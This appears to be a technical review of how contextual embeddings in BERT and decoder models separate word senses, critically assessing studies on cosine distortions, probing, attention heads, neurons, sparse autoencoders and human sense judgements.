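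*Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023) suggests that cosine underestimates the similarity of frequent words because their vectors are longer. Cosine ignores length itself, but the oversized coordinate may explain the effect if it stays constant while the other coordinates grow. If (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) lengthen to (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5), their similarity falls from 0.99 to 0.80, although the smaller coordinates are at right angles in both cases. The vectors of frequent words would look less alike because the constant coordinate makes up less of their length.

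Correcting for frequency is harder than measuring its effect. Zhou and colleagues used cosine similarity and other features to predict people's ratings of how similar two words are in context. Adding frequency raised the share of variance explained only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

Similarity also depends on a word's form. Zhou and colleagues found higher similarities when a word had the same form in both sentences than when it had different forms, such as "carry" and "carries". *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2021) found that word form influences BERT's vectors more than any other factor it examined. Removing this influence made BERT considerably better at detecting changes in a word's meaning over time.

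Cosine distance can also reflect which segment of the input a word is in. BERT adds one learned vector to each token in the first segment and a different one to each token in the second. Each layer adds its result to the vector that a token already has, so some of this difference survives to the end. The word "dog" can therefore get a different final vector just because it is in the second segment, a problem that Mickus and colleagues pointed out.

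Their main measurement is weaker evidence for this segment effect than it seems. They fed BERT-large pairs of consecutive sentences from books and averaged each word's vectors separately for first and second sentences. The mean squared distance from each group's vectors to their own average was always smaller than to the other group's average. But a group's own average always minimizes the mean squared distance to its members, so even a random split would give this result. A comparison with random splits would have shown how much of the difference came from sentence position.

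Their test on whole sentences is more convincing. They added up each sentence's word vectors and compared the cosine similarity of two sentences with people's ratings of how related they were. On one test set, the correlation was 0.59 when BERT processed the sentences separately and 0.37 when it processed them as a pair. On another, it fell from 0.48 to 0.36. Some of the drop could come from attention between the two sentences rather than from the segment vectors.

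The segment effect probably isn't responsible for the drift in the joining experiment, because two sentences linked by "and" form a single segment. If a researcher instead separated the sentences with BERT's [SEP] marker, the two occurrences of "went" would normally receive different segment vectors, and the researcher would have to use the same one for both to make the comparison fair.

### Similar vectors, different predictions

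A language model chooses its next word by multiplying its final vector by a table of learned weights, which gives a score for every word in its vocabulary, and then turning the scores into probabilities. It doesn't compute cosine similarities. Suppose the score for "flew" is five times the second coordinate and the score for "broke" is five times the third. With only these two words to choose from, (10, 1, 0) gives "flew" a probability of 99.3%, and (10, 0, 1) gives it 0.7%. The predictions are nearly opposite, although the vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

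A common measure of how much two sets of predictions differ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With P and Q for the probabilities that the two vectors give to each word, it is

KL divergence = Σ P × log(P ÷ Q)

It is 0 when the predictions are identical and about 4.9 in this example.

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (August 2026), Scott, Pat and Liesaputra compared the two kinds of difference in three decoders, which process text from left to right: GPT-2 small (12 layers), Llama 3.2 3B (28) and Qwen 2.5 32B (64). Each model processed 156 to 167 pairs of sentences that used a homonym in different senses, such as palm trees on a beach and the palm of a hand. Another 86 to 94 pairs used words like "mouse", whose newer sense grew out of an older one.

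At every layer, the researchers measured the cosine distance between the ambiguous word's vectors in the two sentences. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to a vector from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between, to get a set of predictions at each layer. They then used KL divergence to measure how much these predictions differed between the two sentences.

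The study used activation patching to test whether the vectors affect the output. The word's vector at one layer for the first sentence replaced the corresponding vector for the second, and the remaining layers then ran. The score was how many of the ten most probable next words matched those for the first sentence. Patching required the word to be in the same position in both sentences, which left 66 to 86 homonym pairs per model.

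The table gives the results for homonyms. Some KL divergences in the two larger models were infinite, so the researchers ranked them and scaled the ranks from 0 to 1.

| Model | Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Cosine distance (mean) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| | KL divergence (mean) | 2.1 | 10.7 | 16.5 |
| | Overlap after patching | 34% | 79% | 97% |
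| Llama 3.2 3B | Cosine distance (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| | KL divergence (median rank) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| | Overlap after patching | 28% | 73% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Cosine distance (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| | KL divergence (median rank) | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| | Overlap after patching | 23% | 66% | 95% |

In all three models, the vectors are furthest apart in the middle layers and then move partly back together, while the predictions keep diverging. The words with newer senses showed the same pattern. In Llama, switching off single layers reduced the cosine distances by about 14% at most but removed nearly all of the difference in predictions. In GPT-2 and Qwen, both measures mostly declined together.

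Scott and colleagues conclude that the late vectors keep the distinction between senses in a form that cosine distance measures poorly. The 95% patching result is weaker support for this than it appears, because only the scoring step follows the last layer, so a vector transplanted there must bring its predictions with it. The middle-layer figures, from 66% to 79%, are more informative because later layers could still have undone the change. Scott and colleagues also kept only sentence pairs for which the model's predictions clearly differed, so their results can't be used to estimate how often a model separates two senses.

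It is also unclear how much of the measured difference concerns sense. A decoder's vector for a word depends only on that word and the text before it, which may contain little or no information about the sense. One of the pairs is "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". The text is identical up to and including "pen", so any decoder must compute the same vector for "pen" in both. In "The bank of the river was muddy", only "The" comes before "bank".

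The researchers ran a control for word order. In Llama, they measured how far the vector for "cat" moves between "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The median distance in the middle layers was 0.22, compared with 0.55 for homonyms, and homonyms were further apart at every layer. This rules out word order alone as the explanation. But the reordered sentences contain the same words, while the homonym sentences are mostly about different things. A stricter control would use the same word in the same sense in two unrelated sentences.

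Anisotropy could account for some of the late convergence, since the distances are not corrected for it. Scott and colleagues reply that decoder embeddings occupy the narrowest cone in the middle layers, which should make distances smaller there rather than at the end. This seems doubtful for GPT-2, where Timkey and van Schijndel report an average similarity between random words of 0.46 to 0.52 in the middle layers and 0.89 in the last. Since unrelated words also move closer together late in GPT-2, the two senses may simply be moving with them.

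Even with these problems, the study is good evidence that cosine distance and predictions can change in opposite directions. Capone and colleagues had found a related mismatch in *Lost in Disambiguation* (2024) when they asked chat models to rate how similar the uses of an ambiguous word were. According to Scott and colleagues, the ratings tracked human judgements moderately well but correlated only weakly with the similarities of the models' own embeddings. A model that writes a rating can use everything its layers extract from both sentences, whereas cosine compares only two vectors.

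### What carries over to BERT

Nobody seems to have repeated the rating or patching experiments on BERT, and there are reasons to expect a different result. BERT uses the words on both sides, so its vector for "pen" can reflect both "writing" and "pigs". It also learned to predict hidden words at their own positions rather than the next word. According to the *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, later layers are typically more informative about word meaning in models like BERT, while one study of a Llama model found a peak at about layers 6 to 8 of 32.

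The 2019 BERT results show a faint parallel. The nearest-centroid rule kept getting more accurate in the later layers even as the clusters on the maps partly merged, which fits the idea that two senses can move closer together and remain easy to separate. But the maps could have distorted the distances, so the parallel is only suggestive.

A small cosine distance in BERT therefore can't show that a distinction is absent. Showing that would take a failed probe or predictions that don't change with the sense, and even a linear probe could miss information that a more complex one would find. The known distortions explain why similarities look so high and ratios so close to 1, but they explain far fewer of BERT's sense errors, most of which remain after removing the oversized coordinate or retraining the directions.

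For software that relies on cosine, it makes little difference whether the model or the measure is at fault. Search engines that rank stored vectors by cosine similarity and programs that group documents by cosine distance have no later layers to recover a distinction that cosine misses. With a fixed cut-off, such systems would also tend to treat uses of common words as more different than people do. Scott and colleagues suggest taking vectors from the middle layers or combining them with the model's predictions, but they didn't test either idea in a search system. Commercial systems often average the vectors of a whole passage and use models trained specially for search, so the size of the problem could be quite different there.

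The best layer can also depend on the correction. Luo and colleagues found that BERT did best on their word-in-context test at layer 7 with its ordinary vectors, and at layer 10 after they set one coordinate to zero.

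## Which parts of the network tell senses apart

Researchers disagree about which of BERT-base's twelve layers separates senses best. Some have also studied individual neurons and the attention heads that bring in context within the layers. Their results help explain how two senses of a word can have very similar embeddings and still be easy to tell apart.

### From layer to layer in BERT

Zhao and colleagues trained separate probes for their 34 broad classes on each layer. The F1 score rose from 0.645 after the first layer to 0.831 after the twelfth. The second layer added the most, 0.043, and the last two together added 0.003. More than three quarters of the gain had come by the seventh layer.

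Most of the interpretation of a word in context therefore happens in the lower layers. The top layers still have the highest scores because each layer builds on the one below. Sense information enters the network at the bottom, though the top layers may contain the most of it.

These results are mainly about names, since people, places, organizations and works of art make up about 74% of the test items. Telling Apple the company from the fruit may take less context than telling lamb the animal from lamb the meat.

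Tufa, Beinborn and Vossen, in *A WordNet View on Crosslingual Contextualized Language Models*, ran a similar test on names like "Mercury" and "Sirius", which can refer to a place, an organization or a person. For BERT, they compared the input vectors with the third and the last layer. The third layer scored slightly higher than the last in four of six comparisons, the same in one and lower in one. They had picked the third layer because it did best in most of their experiments, so the comparison may slightly favor it. Even so, a few layers seem to be enough to distinguish such broad categories.

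The same researchers found that context corrects much, but not all, of the bias towards a name's usual meaning. They tested XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, on names that mostly refer to places. The F1 score for recognizing such a name when it referred to a person was 0.25 on the input vectors, 0.73 at the third layer and 0.67 at the last. When it referred to a place, the scores were 0.82, 0.90 and 0.90.

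Further training can also change how a layer encodes sense information. When Zhao and colleagues trained BERT to label parts of speech, the score of their original probe on the last layer fell from 0.835 to 0.072. A new probe on the same layer reached 0.735, so most of the information was still there, but in directions the old probe didn't use. The lower layers changed much less.

### Inside a single layer

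Each layer has several stages, and most researchers study the vectors from the last one. *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2024) uses vectors from three stages of every BERT-base layer: the result of attention, the 3,072 intermediate values of the small network that follows, and the layer's final output.

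They first compared a word's vectors in two sentences that use it in different senses. The average cosine similarity was 0.63 for attention, 0.73 for the intermediate values and 0.86 for the output. The output is probably more similar because it includes the vector the word already had. Without pairs that share a sense for comparison, a low similarity could mean that attention separates senses well, or only that its results vary a lot with any change of context.

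Linear probes gave more direct evidence. In short sentences such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief", where the ambiguous word was always the second word, the probes did best in the middle and upper layers. This pattern didn't hold for longer sentences in which the word's position varied. On one set of news and encyclopedia sentences, the probes scored about the same at every layer and stage. On a smaller set with one sentence per sense, they scored very poorly.

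The poor scores on the smaller set are weak evidence about BERT, because if a sense has only one sentence and it goes into the test portion, the probe has no example of that sense to learn from. The flat scores on the larger set are harder to explain. Vijayakumar and colleagues suspect that the size of the set and the uneven numbers of examples per sense hid any differences between layers. Their caution about generalizing from short, uniform sentences still seems right.

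### The best layer differs between models

*Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2025) makes the widest comparison, testing 21 models from four families on English and Chinese homonyms. GPT-4o wrote ten sentences for each of two meanings of every English homonym, and linguists checked the sentences.

The researchers converted cosine similarities into angles and calculated a disambiguation score:

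score = (similarity within a meaning − baseline) − (similarity between meanings − baseline)

Each similarity is 90 minus the angle in degrees, and each baseline is the same quantity for randomly chosen words. If the baselines are equal, they cancel, and the score is how many degrees wider the angle is between uses with different meanings than between uses that share a meaning. The table shows the best English layer for some of the models.

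| Model | Parameters | Best layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 7 of 12 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 15 of 24 | 20.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 11 of 12 | 11.4 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 434 million | 12 of 24 | 25.3 |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 9 of 12 | 9.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 of 48 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | in the lowest third | 16.9 |

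The Qwen 2.5 models peaked in the lower to middle layers, with a best score of 15.1. No single depth separates meanings best in all models, even when their designs are similar. RoBERTa-base has much the same design as BERT-base but peaks four layers later. The best layer can also differ by language within one model, since a multilingual version of DeBERTa did best at layer 6 in English and layer 11 in Chinese.

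BERT-base also scores higher than a Llama model more than 70 times its size. This doesn't show that BERT-base understands homonyms better, because the Llama model's vector for a word can't reflect the words after it, and the model's predictions may separate meanings that its vectors don't.

For BERT-base, the studies give several answers:

| Study | Method | Result for BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Coenen and colleagues | nearest sense centroid | accuracy rises through the layers |
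| Zhao and colleagues | neural probe, 34 classes | highest at layer 12, nearly flat from layer 10 |
| Tufa and colleagues | neural probe, three classes | layer 3 about as good as layer 12 |
| Luo and colleagues | cosine cut-off | layer 7, or layer 10 with one coordinate removed |
| Ma and colleagues | angles between vectors | layer 7 |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the methods. The two studies that use raw cosines or angles point to layer 7, while the centroids and the 34-class probe point to later layers. BERT's oversized coordinate could produce this pattern, because it dominates cosine similarity in the later layers. Subtracting a baseline doesn't remove this effect. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) are 8 degrees apart, but removing the first coordinate makes them 90 degrees apart. If uses with the same meaning have identical vectors, the disambiguation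 score is 8 with that coordinate and 90 without it, because equal baselines cancel in both cases.

Ma and colleagues would need to recalculate their scores with corrected vectors to show how much of the peak at layer 7 is real. Tufa and colleagues probably found so little gain after layer 3 because their task required only a coarse choice between person, place and organization.

### Attention heads that find the cue

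Information from the surrounding words reaches a word's vector only through attention, so some attention heads must pick up the cues to its sense. Rivière and Trott looked for these heads in Pythia, whose developers released copies of each model from many points during training. They could therefore check whether a head began to attend to cues at the same time as the model began to separate senses.

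The researchers measured sense separation by how well the cosine distances between a model's vectors matched people's ratings of how related two uses of a word were, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The distances explained 15% of the variation in ratings for the fully trained model with 14 million parameters and 52% for the one with 410 million. The best Pythia model, with 6.9 billion, reached 60%.

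The small model improved abruptly at around training steps 1,000 and 2,000. By then it was close to its final performance, after only 1.4% of its training. Two heads in its third layer began to attend strongly to the cue at about the same time.

Inserting a phrase like "kind of" between the cue and the noun showed that the two heads work differently. One still attended to the adjective. The other switched to "of", so it had mostly been attending to whatever word came just before the noun. The more robust heads in the larger model didn't depend on the cue's position in this way.

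To test whether the heads mattered, the researchers set their query and key matrices to zero. Every token then gets the same score, so the head takes an even average of all the tokens available to it. In the small model, this cut the match with human ratings by about a fifth more than disabling other heads in the same layer did. In the larger model, disabling six heads had a tiny effect that disappeared by the last layers. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, and others may do the same job.

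Rivière and Trott leave open the possibility that the heads are not specialized for ambiguity. The small model learned that "wooden beam" is more likely than "beam wooden" at about the same point in training as it learned to tell senses apart, and progress on word order predicted progress on senses. A head that links adjectives to their nouns would help with "marinated lamb", but it would presumably also link the words in "marinated pork", which isn't ambiguous.

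Nine versions of the small model, each started from different random values, all improved at about the same time. But the head that attended most to the cue was in the third layer in roughly half of them and in the fourth layer in the rest. If BERT varies in the same way, the exact layer where a study finds sense information may depend partly on chance during training.

### Same word or same meaning

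Researchers often find that a single neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activity. But a neuron that responds to both a savings bank and a river bank may simply be responding to the word "bank".

To separate these explanations, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared pairs of sentences, varying whether the two target words shared a form and whether they shared a meaning. They took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor and chose two clearly different senses of each. For every target word, they recorded the intermediate values inside each layer, where each value is the activity of one neuron. Vijayakumar and colleagues had examined the same stage.

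A toy version shows what the comparison measures. Suppose that four neurons respond to the word "bank", the word "lender", the idea of finance and the idea of a river. "Bank" is (3, 0, 1, 0) in a text about money and (3, 0, 0, 1) in one about a river, and "lender" is (0, 3, 1, 0). The cosine similarities are:

| | Same word | Different word |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 1.0 (two savings banks) | 0.1 (savings bank and lender) |
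| Different meaning | 0.9 (savings bank and river bank) | 0.0 (river bank and lender) |

The researchers summarize the four averages in a lexical ratio:

ratio = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) ÷ (both the same − both different)

In the example, this is (0.9 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0) = 0.8. A ratio above zero means sharing a word produces more overlap than sharing a meaning.

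The ratio is easy to misread as the share of the overlap that comes from the word. If the effects of word and meaning simply add up, as they roughly did in the study, that share is

(1 + ratio) ÷ 2

which is 90% in the example. A ratio of zero would mean an even split. The next table applies this to the results for two models.

| Layer | GPT-2 small: ratio | Share from the word | BERT-base: ratio | Share from the word |
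|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.74 | 87% | 0.66 | 83% |
| Seventh | 0.42 | 71% | 0.37 | 68% |
| Last | 0.29 | 65% | 0.21 | 60% |

Meaning accounts for more of the overlap in deeper layers, but the word itself still accounts for the larger share at the last layer. Ait Hou and Hwa found that sharing a word mattered more than sharing a meaning in all nine models they tested, which included BERT-base, its relative ELECTRA and a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters. On Wikipedia sentences with 20 nouns, GPT-2's ratio fell from 0.98 to 0.57. The ratio fell in a similar way on SemCor, and the researchers call the two results a close match, but the Wikipedia values are much higher, so the exact shares depend heavily on the choice of words and texts.

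The comparison may also favour word form over meaning, because two uses of "bank" have exactly the same form but synonyms rarely have exactly the same meaning. Better-matched synonyms would probably overlap more and lower the ratio.

In BERT, the overlap could be left over from the input. Two uses of "bank" start with the same token vector, and each layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it. The ratio is 0.78 for BERT's token vectors and lower in every later layer. In GPT-2 and the other left-to-right models, the ratio rises slightly from the token vectors to the first layer, so these models seem to strengthen the word's identity before weakening it.

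### Neurons that separate senses

Ait Hou and Hwa then looked for neurons that distinguish the two senses of a word. For each neuron, they calculated

selectivity = |average activity in sense A − average activity in sense B| ÷ standard deviation within a sense

A neuron with averages of 0.9 and 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a selectivity of 3. The researchers called neurons with a selectivity above 2 sense-selective, and active neurons with a selectivity below 0.5 sense-blind. Fewer than 1% of BERT's neurons, about 18 to 27 of the 3,072 in each layer, were sense-selective.

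In GPT-2, linear probes identified a word's sense with 91.1% accuracy from sense-selective neurons, 68.9% from random ones and 41.9% from sense-blind ones. Probes on all three groups identified the word itself about 85% of the time.

The gap between 91.1% and 41.9% is probably too large, because the researchers seem to have chosen the neurons and tested the probes on the same sentences. Neurons chosen because they differ between senses in those sentences are likely to do well on them, even when part of the difference is chance. Those chosen because they don't differ are likely to do badly, which could be why the sense-blind neurons did worse than guessing. Small samples add to the problem. With only five sentences per sense, chance alone would give roughly 1% of neurons a selectivity above 2, though this would rarely happen with about ten sentences per sense, which the average word had.

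The gap was much smaller in a second test on the 20 nouns from Wikipedia, where the most selective quarter of GPT-2's neurons reached 89.8%, all neurons together reached 88.3%, and the sense-blind ones reached 83.6%. Evidently, neurons that hardly distinguish two senses individually can do so quite well as a group.

The researchers also replaced the activity of chosen neurons with its average to test whether GPT-2 used them. Before this change, GPT-2 favoured words that suited the right sense 73% of the time. Replacing the activity of sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, while doing the same to sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than one. The sense-selective neurons therefore contribute to the model's choice of sense, but it keeps most of its ability without them.

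Ait Hou and Hwa tried to remove the word's identity from GPT-2's activity. They subtracted the average activity for a word's synonyms from the average for the word itself, and used these differences to find directions that represent word form. After they removed 50 such directions from the model's 3,072 dimensions, synonyms overlapped more than different senses of the same word did. Overlap had been 0.119 higher for senses of the same word, and was now 0.028 higher for synonyms.

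The paper reports that the overlap between senses rose by 0.031 and the overlap between synonyms fell by 0.116, but those changes would have widened the gap. The signs are probably reversed, since a fall of 0.031 and a rise of 0.116 give exactly the reported result. If so, the removal mainly made synonyms more alike, and two senses of a word still overlapped nearly as much as before.

### Sparse autoencoders

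If single neurons respond to several things, it may help to rewrite their activity in cleaner units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to do this. It rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of a large set:

vector ≈ constant + Σ (activity of feature i × direction of feature i)

Training penalizes both the error in this approximation and the total activity of the features, so most features stay at or near zero. Ideally, "bank" would activate one feature in texts about money and another in texts about rivers.

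Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested this on 1,112 pairs of sentences that shared a word. Half of the pairs used the word in the same sense. They checked whether the word's most active feature was the same in both sentences. The table gives the results for autoencoders that other researchers had released.

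| Model | Same top feature, same sense | Same top feature, different senses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% |

A perfect autoencoder would score 100% and 0%. The one for GPT-2 separates senses to some degree, and the other two hardly do. When the separation succeeds, the features are easy to interpret. In a sentence about astronauts, the top feature for "space" was associated with words like "flight" and "gravity". In a sentence about the space between someone's teeth, it was associated with words like "layout" and "vacated". The test uses only the most active feature, so if that feature represents the word itself, the test could miss a weaker one that carries the sense.

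Minegishi and colleagues also found that features differed between senses more often in GPT-2's deeper layers, and more often in the output of attention than in other parts of the layer. The attention result has the same weakness as Vijayakumar and colleagues' similarities, because attention features also changed more often when the sense stayed the same. Minegishi and colleagues note that features chosen at random would differ for nearly every pair.

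Ait Hou and Hwa counted every active autoencoder feature instead of only the strongest. Depending on the layer, between 18% and 36% of the features active for an ambiguous word in GPT-2 or Pythia 410M responded about equally to both senses. An autoencoder with four times as many features did no better. Ait Hou and Hwa didn't test autoencoders for BERT.

Some of these features may not be faulty. A feature that represents the word "bank" should respond to both of its senses, and so should a feature that represents nouns. One of Ait Hou and Hwa's examples fits neither description. It responded to 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "win", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. They say that it encodes word form, but a feature shared by so many words can't identify any of them. It may represent something more general, such as a grammatical property.

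### Why a shared spelling need not cause confusion

Much of the overlap between two senses of a word thus seems to come from the word itself, which both vectors encode along with a smaller signal for the sense. Like BERT's oversized coordinate, this shared part raises the similarity between the senses without making them hard to separate. In the toy example, the two uses of "bank" have a similarity of 0.9, but subtracting one vector from the other cancels the shared part and leaves only the difference in meaning, (0, 0, 1, −1).

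Both sense centroids for "went" contain the word's identity, so that identity can't explain the errors in the joining experiment either. The added context must have changed the smaller signal that distinguishes the two senses.

The evidence for this in BERT is still indirect, because Ait Hou and Hwa measured neurons inside the layers, whereas most studies of BERT's senses use the layers' outputs. They found the same pattern in the results of attention. Each layer's output combines the results of the neurons and attention with the word's earlier vector, so the pattern probably holds in the outputs too. One could check by subtracting a word's average vector from the vector for each use before comparing them. This would remove what the uses share, including spelling, but the remaining differences would still reflect topic and grammar as well as sense.

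## How people divide the same meanings, and how closely BERT matches them

Most of the tests so far measured BERT against dictionaries or WordNet, but people don't necessarily divide meanings the way a dictionary does. Where BERT's embedding space has no clear boundaries between senses, it could match human knowledge well, or people could separate those senses more sharply than BERT does.

### Five accounts of the mental lexicon

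Psychologists call a person's stored knowledge of words the mental lexicon. In their 2023 paper, Trott and Bergen compare five accounts of how it holds the senses of an ambiguous word.

Two of the accounts liken the mental lexicon to a printed dictionary. In the sense enumeration account, people store every sense as its own entry, so "pet chicken" and "roast chicken" are as separate as the two meanings of "bat". Critics call this wasteful, since most words have several senses. In the core representation account, only unrelated meanings have separate entries. Related senses share one core meaning, and people derive each sense from it by rule. "Bake" would have a single core, and the verb's object would determine whether it means changing something (baking a potato) or making something (baking a cake).

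The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman rejected the idea that the mind stores words as dictionary entries. In his view, a word is a cue that shifts the mind's state within a continuous space, and context helps determine where that state ends up. A sense is only a convenient name for a region that the word's uses often reach. Trott and Bergen call the strictest version of this idea pure exemplar theory. BERT resembles it because it produces a vector for every use of a word and has no list of senses.

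Trott and Bergen add two hybrid theories. In hybrid meaning theory, the space of meanings is continuous, but sense categories draw uses of the same sense together and push different senses apart. Similarly, speech sounds vary continuously, but listeners notice a difference between two consonants more easily than an equally large difference within one. In hybrid+ theory, the categories also push the senses of homonyms apart more strongly than those of polysemous words.

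The accounts make different predictions about what slows people down when they read the same word twice in a row:

| Account | A less similar context | A change of sense | A bigger cost for homonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense enumeration | no | yes | no |
| Core representation | no | yes | yes |
| Pure exemplar | yes | no | no |
| Hybrid | yes | yes | no |
| Hybrid+ | yes | yes | yes |

Each column applies only if the other factors are equal, which earlier experiments couldn't ensure. In a 2001 study by Klein and Murphy, people who had seen "wrapping paper" recognized "paper" less reliably in "liberal paper" than in "shredded paper". The change of sense could explain this, but so could the larger change in context. To separate the two explanations, researchers need a measure of contextual difference that doesn't depend on sense labels. Trott and Bergen used the cosine distance between BERT's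 embeddings.

### Ratings of how related two uses are

Trott and Bergen (2021), in *RAW-C*, compared BERT's distances with people's judgements. They chose 112 ambiguous words, 38 of them homonyms and 74 polysemous, and wrote two sentences for each of two senses per word. Most of a word's sentences differed in only one place, as in "He saw a fruit bat", "a furry bat", "a wooden bat" and "a baseball bat". Each word's four sentences made six pairs, for a total of 672. Seventy-seven students rated how related the two uses in a pair were, from 0 (totally unrelated) to 4 (same meaning).

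Pairs that shared a sense had an average rating of 3.46, compared with 1.31 for pairs that didn't. Among pairs with different senses, the median rating was 0 for homonyms and 2 for polysemous words. Ratings for the polysemous words varied widely. Raters considered "marinated lamb" and "baby lamb" closely related, but "hostile atmosphere" and "gaseous atmosphere" much less so.

BERT's distances had a rank correlation of −0.58 with the average ratings, slightly better than ELMo's −0.53. The correlations are negative because related uses should be close together. A single rater's answers had an average correlation of 0.79 with everyone else's average. The lowest for any rater was 0.55, so BERT matched the average ratings about as closely as the least typical rater did.

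Together, BERT's and ELMo's distances explained 37% of the variance in the ratings. Two facts from the dictionary, whether the uses shared a sense and whether the word was a homonym, explained 66%. Adding the distances to these raised the figure to 71%, a small but statistically significant gain, so the raters were also responding to differences within the dictionary's categories.

Compared with people's ratings, BERT's cosine distances overstated the differences between uses of the same sense and understated the differences between the two meanings of a homonym. Trott and Bergen take this as a sign that people compress differences within a sense and exaggerate differences between senses. But any imperfect measure would produce some of this pattern. If the distances were pure noise, the best prediction for every pair would be the overall average rating of about 2.0, which is 1.4 too low for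 pairs that share a sense and 0.7 too high for pairs that don't. The pattern confirms that cosine distance misses part of the difference between senses, but it isn't separate evidence that people compress or exaggerate those differences.

The design also favors the dictionary. Trott and Bergen chose words with two distinct senses and wrote clear examples of each, so few uses in the test fall between senses. The ratings still didn't match the dictionary perfectly. A classifier given only each pair's average rating correctly predicted whether the dictionary put both uses under the same sense for 86.8% of pairs. Always answering "different" would be correct for two thirds of them.

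### The cost of changing sense

Trott and Bergen acknowledge another drawback of ratings. Asking people whether two uses have the "same meaning" may encourage them to think in dictionary senses, even if they don't when reading. The 2023 experiments therefore measured how quickly people understood a sentence.

In the first experiment, 180 students read sentences one at a time and pressed a key to show whether each made sense. Some sentences came in pairs that differed in one word. After "They liked the marinated lamb", a participant might see "They liked the roasted lamb", which keeps the same sense of "lamb", or "They liked the friendly lamb", which changes it. The pairs used 104 of the words from the rating study, and nonsensical sentences between them kept people from always answering yes.

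When the sense stayed the same, the students judged the second sentence correctly 89.3% of the time and took an average of 1,068 milliseconds. When it changed, they were correct 79.9% of the time and took 1,159 milliseconds. All of these sentences were meaningful, so every error was a rejection, and a change of sense nearly doubled the rejection rate, from 10.7% to 20.1%.

Changing the sense still had an effect after Trott and Bergen controlled for BERT's distance between the two uses, which pure exemplar theory doesn't predict. A larger BERT distance also slowed people down whether or not the sense changed, which neither dictionary account predicts. Distance had no clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because a yes-or-no answer is too coarse to show a small effect.

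Changing the sense of a word impaired people's performance no more for homonyms than for polysemous words. People made more errors on homonyms, but they also did so on the first sentence in a pair, before any change of sense. The sentences with homonyms were probably just harder or less natural.

The second experiment, with 187 new participants, corrected for each sentence's difficulty on its own and produced the same pattern. Trott and Bergen therefore favour hybrid meaning theory. The results don't rule out hybrid+ theory, but the distinction it adds between homonyms and polysemous words didn't help explain them. BERT's distance also predicted response times when both sentences used the same sense, so people don't seem to represent a sense as a single point.

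These experiments show that BERT's distance can't fully explain why people respond more slowly when a word changes sense, but another continuous distance might. Suppose that response times depend only on the true distance between two uses, which is 0.2 for a pair within one sense and 0.6 for a pair across senses, and that BERT puts both at 0.4. People will respond more slowly to the pair that crosses senses. Because BERT's distances are equal, the delay will appear in a statistical analysis to come from the sense boundary, even though only distance caused it.

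Trott and Bergen considered this objection and tried to improve BERT's distances without using sense labels. One formula shrank every distance below a cut-off by a fixed amount and enlarged every distance above it by the same amount:

new distance = distance − b, if distance ≤ cut-off

new distance = distance + b, if distance > cut-off

With the best settings, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.59 in magnitude, and a more flexible formula raised it to 0.62. Replacing the cut-off with the dictionary's sense labels raised the two correlations to 0.76 and 0.77. The researchers conclude that the sense categories must contain information missing from the patterns of word use that BERT learned.

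That conclusion is too strong, because no formula applied to cosine distance can recover information that cosine distance leaves out. Any such formula would give the two pairs at 0.4 the same value. Linear probes can separate senses that are close in cosine distance, so a fairer test would derive the distance from a probe trained on other words.

The researchers also tried ELMo, BERT-large, a measure of how predictable the word was, and a measure of how similar the senses are in perception and movement. None of these removed the effect of changing sense. BERT-large predicted the relatedness ratings better than BERT-base but the response times worse, so a closer match to one kind of human judgement doesn't guarantee a closer match to another. The evidence that people have real sense categories is fairly good, but it depends on how well these measures capture continuous differences in meaning.

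### Closer matches between BERT and people

Three other studies report more favourable results for BERT. Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020), in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, asked students to arrange the WordNet senses of 32 words on a screen, with related senses close together. For each sense, the students saw a definition and an example sentence from SemCor. The researchers compared the arrangements with cosine similarities between BERT-base's sense centroids, also computed from SemCor.

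The correlation was 0.565, almost the same as in the rating study. The result for homonyms was more favourable. Nair and colleagues found that BERT's centroids were reliably further apart for unrelated meanings than for related senses, matching how the students arranged them. Trott and Bergen had found no statistically clear sign that BERT and ELMo place homonyms further apart than polysemous words.

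The senses that people consider most alike also tend to be the hardest to separate in BERT's space. Nair and colleagues trained a classifier on BERT's vectors and counted how often it mistook one sense for another. These confusions correlated at 0.65 with the students' judgements of relatedness, compared with 0.52 for cosine similarity on the same words. The classifier's average F1 score was 0.99 for unrelated meanings and 0.75 for related senses.

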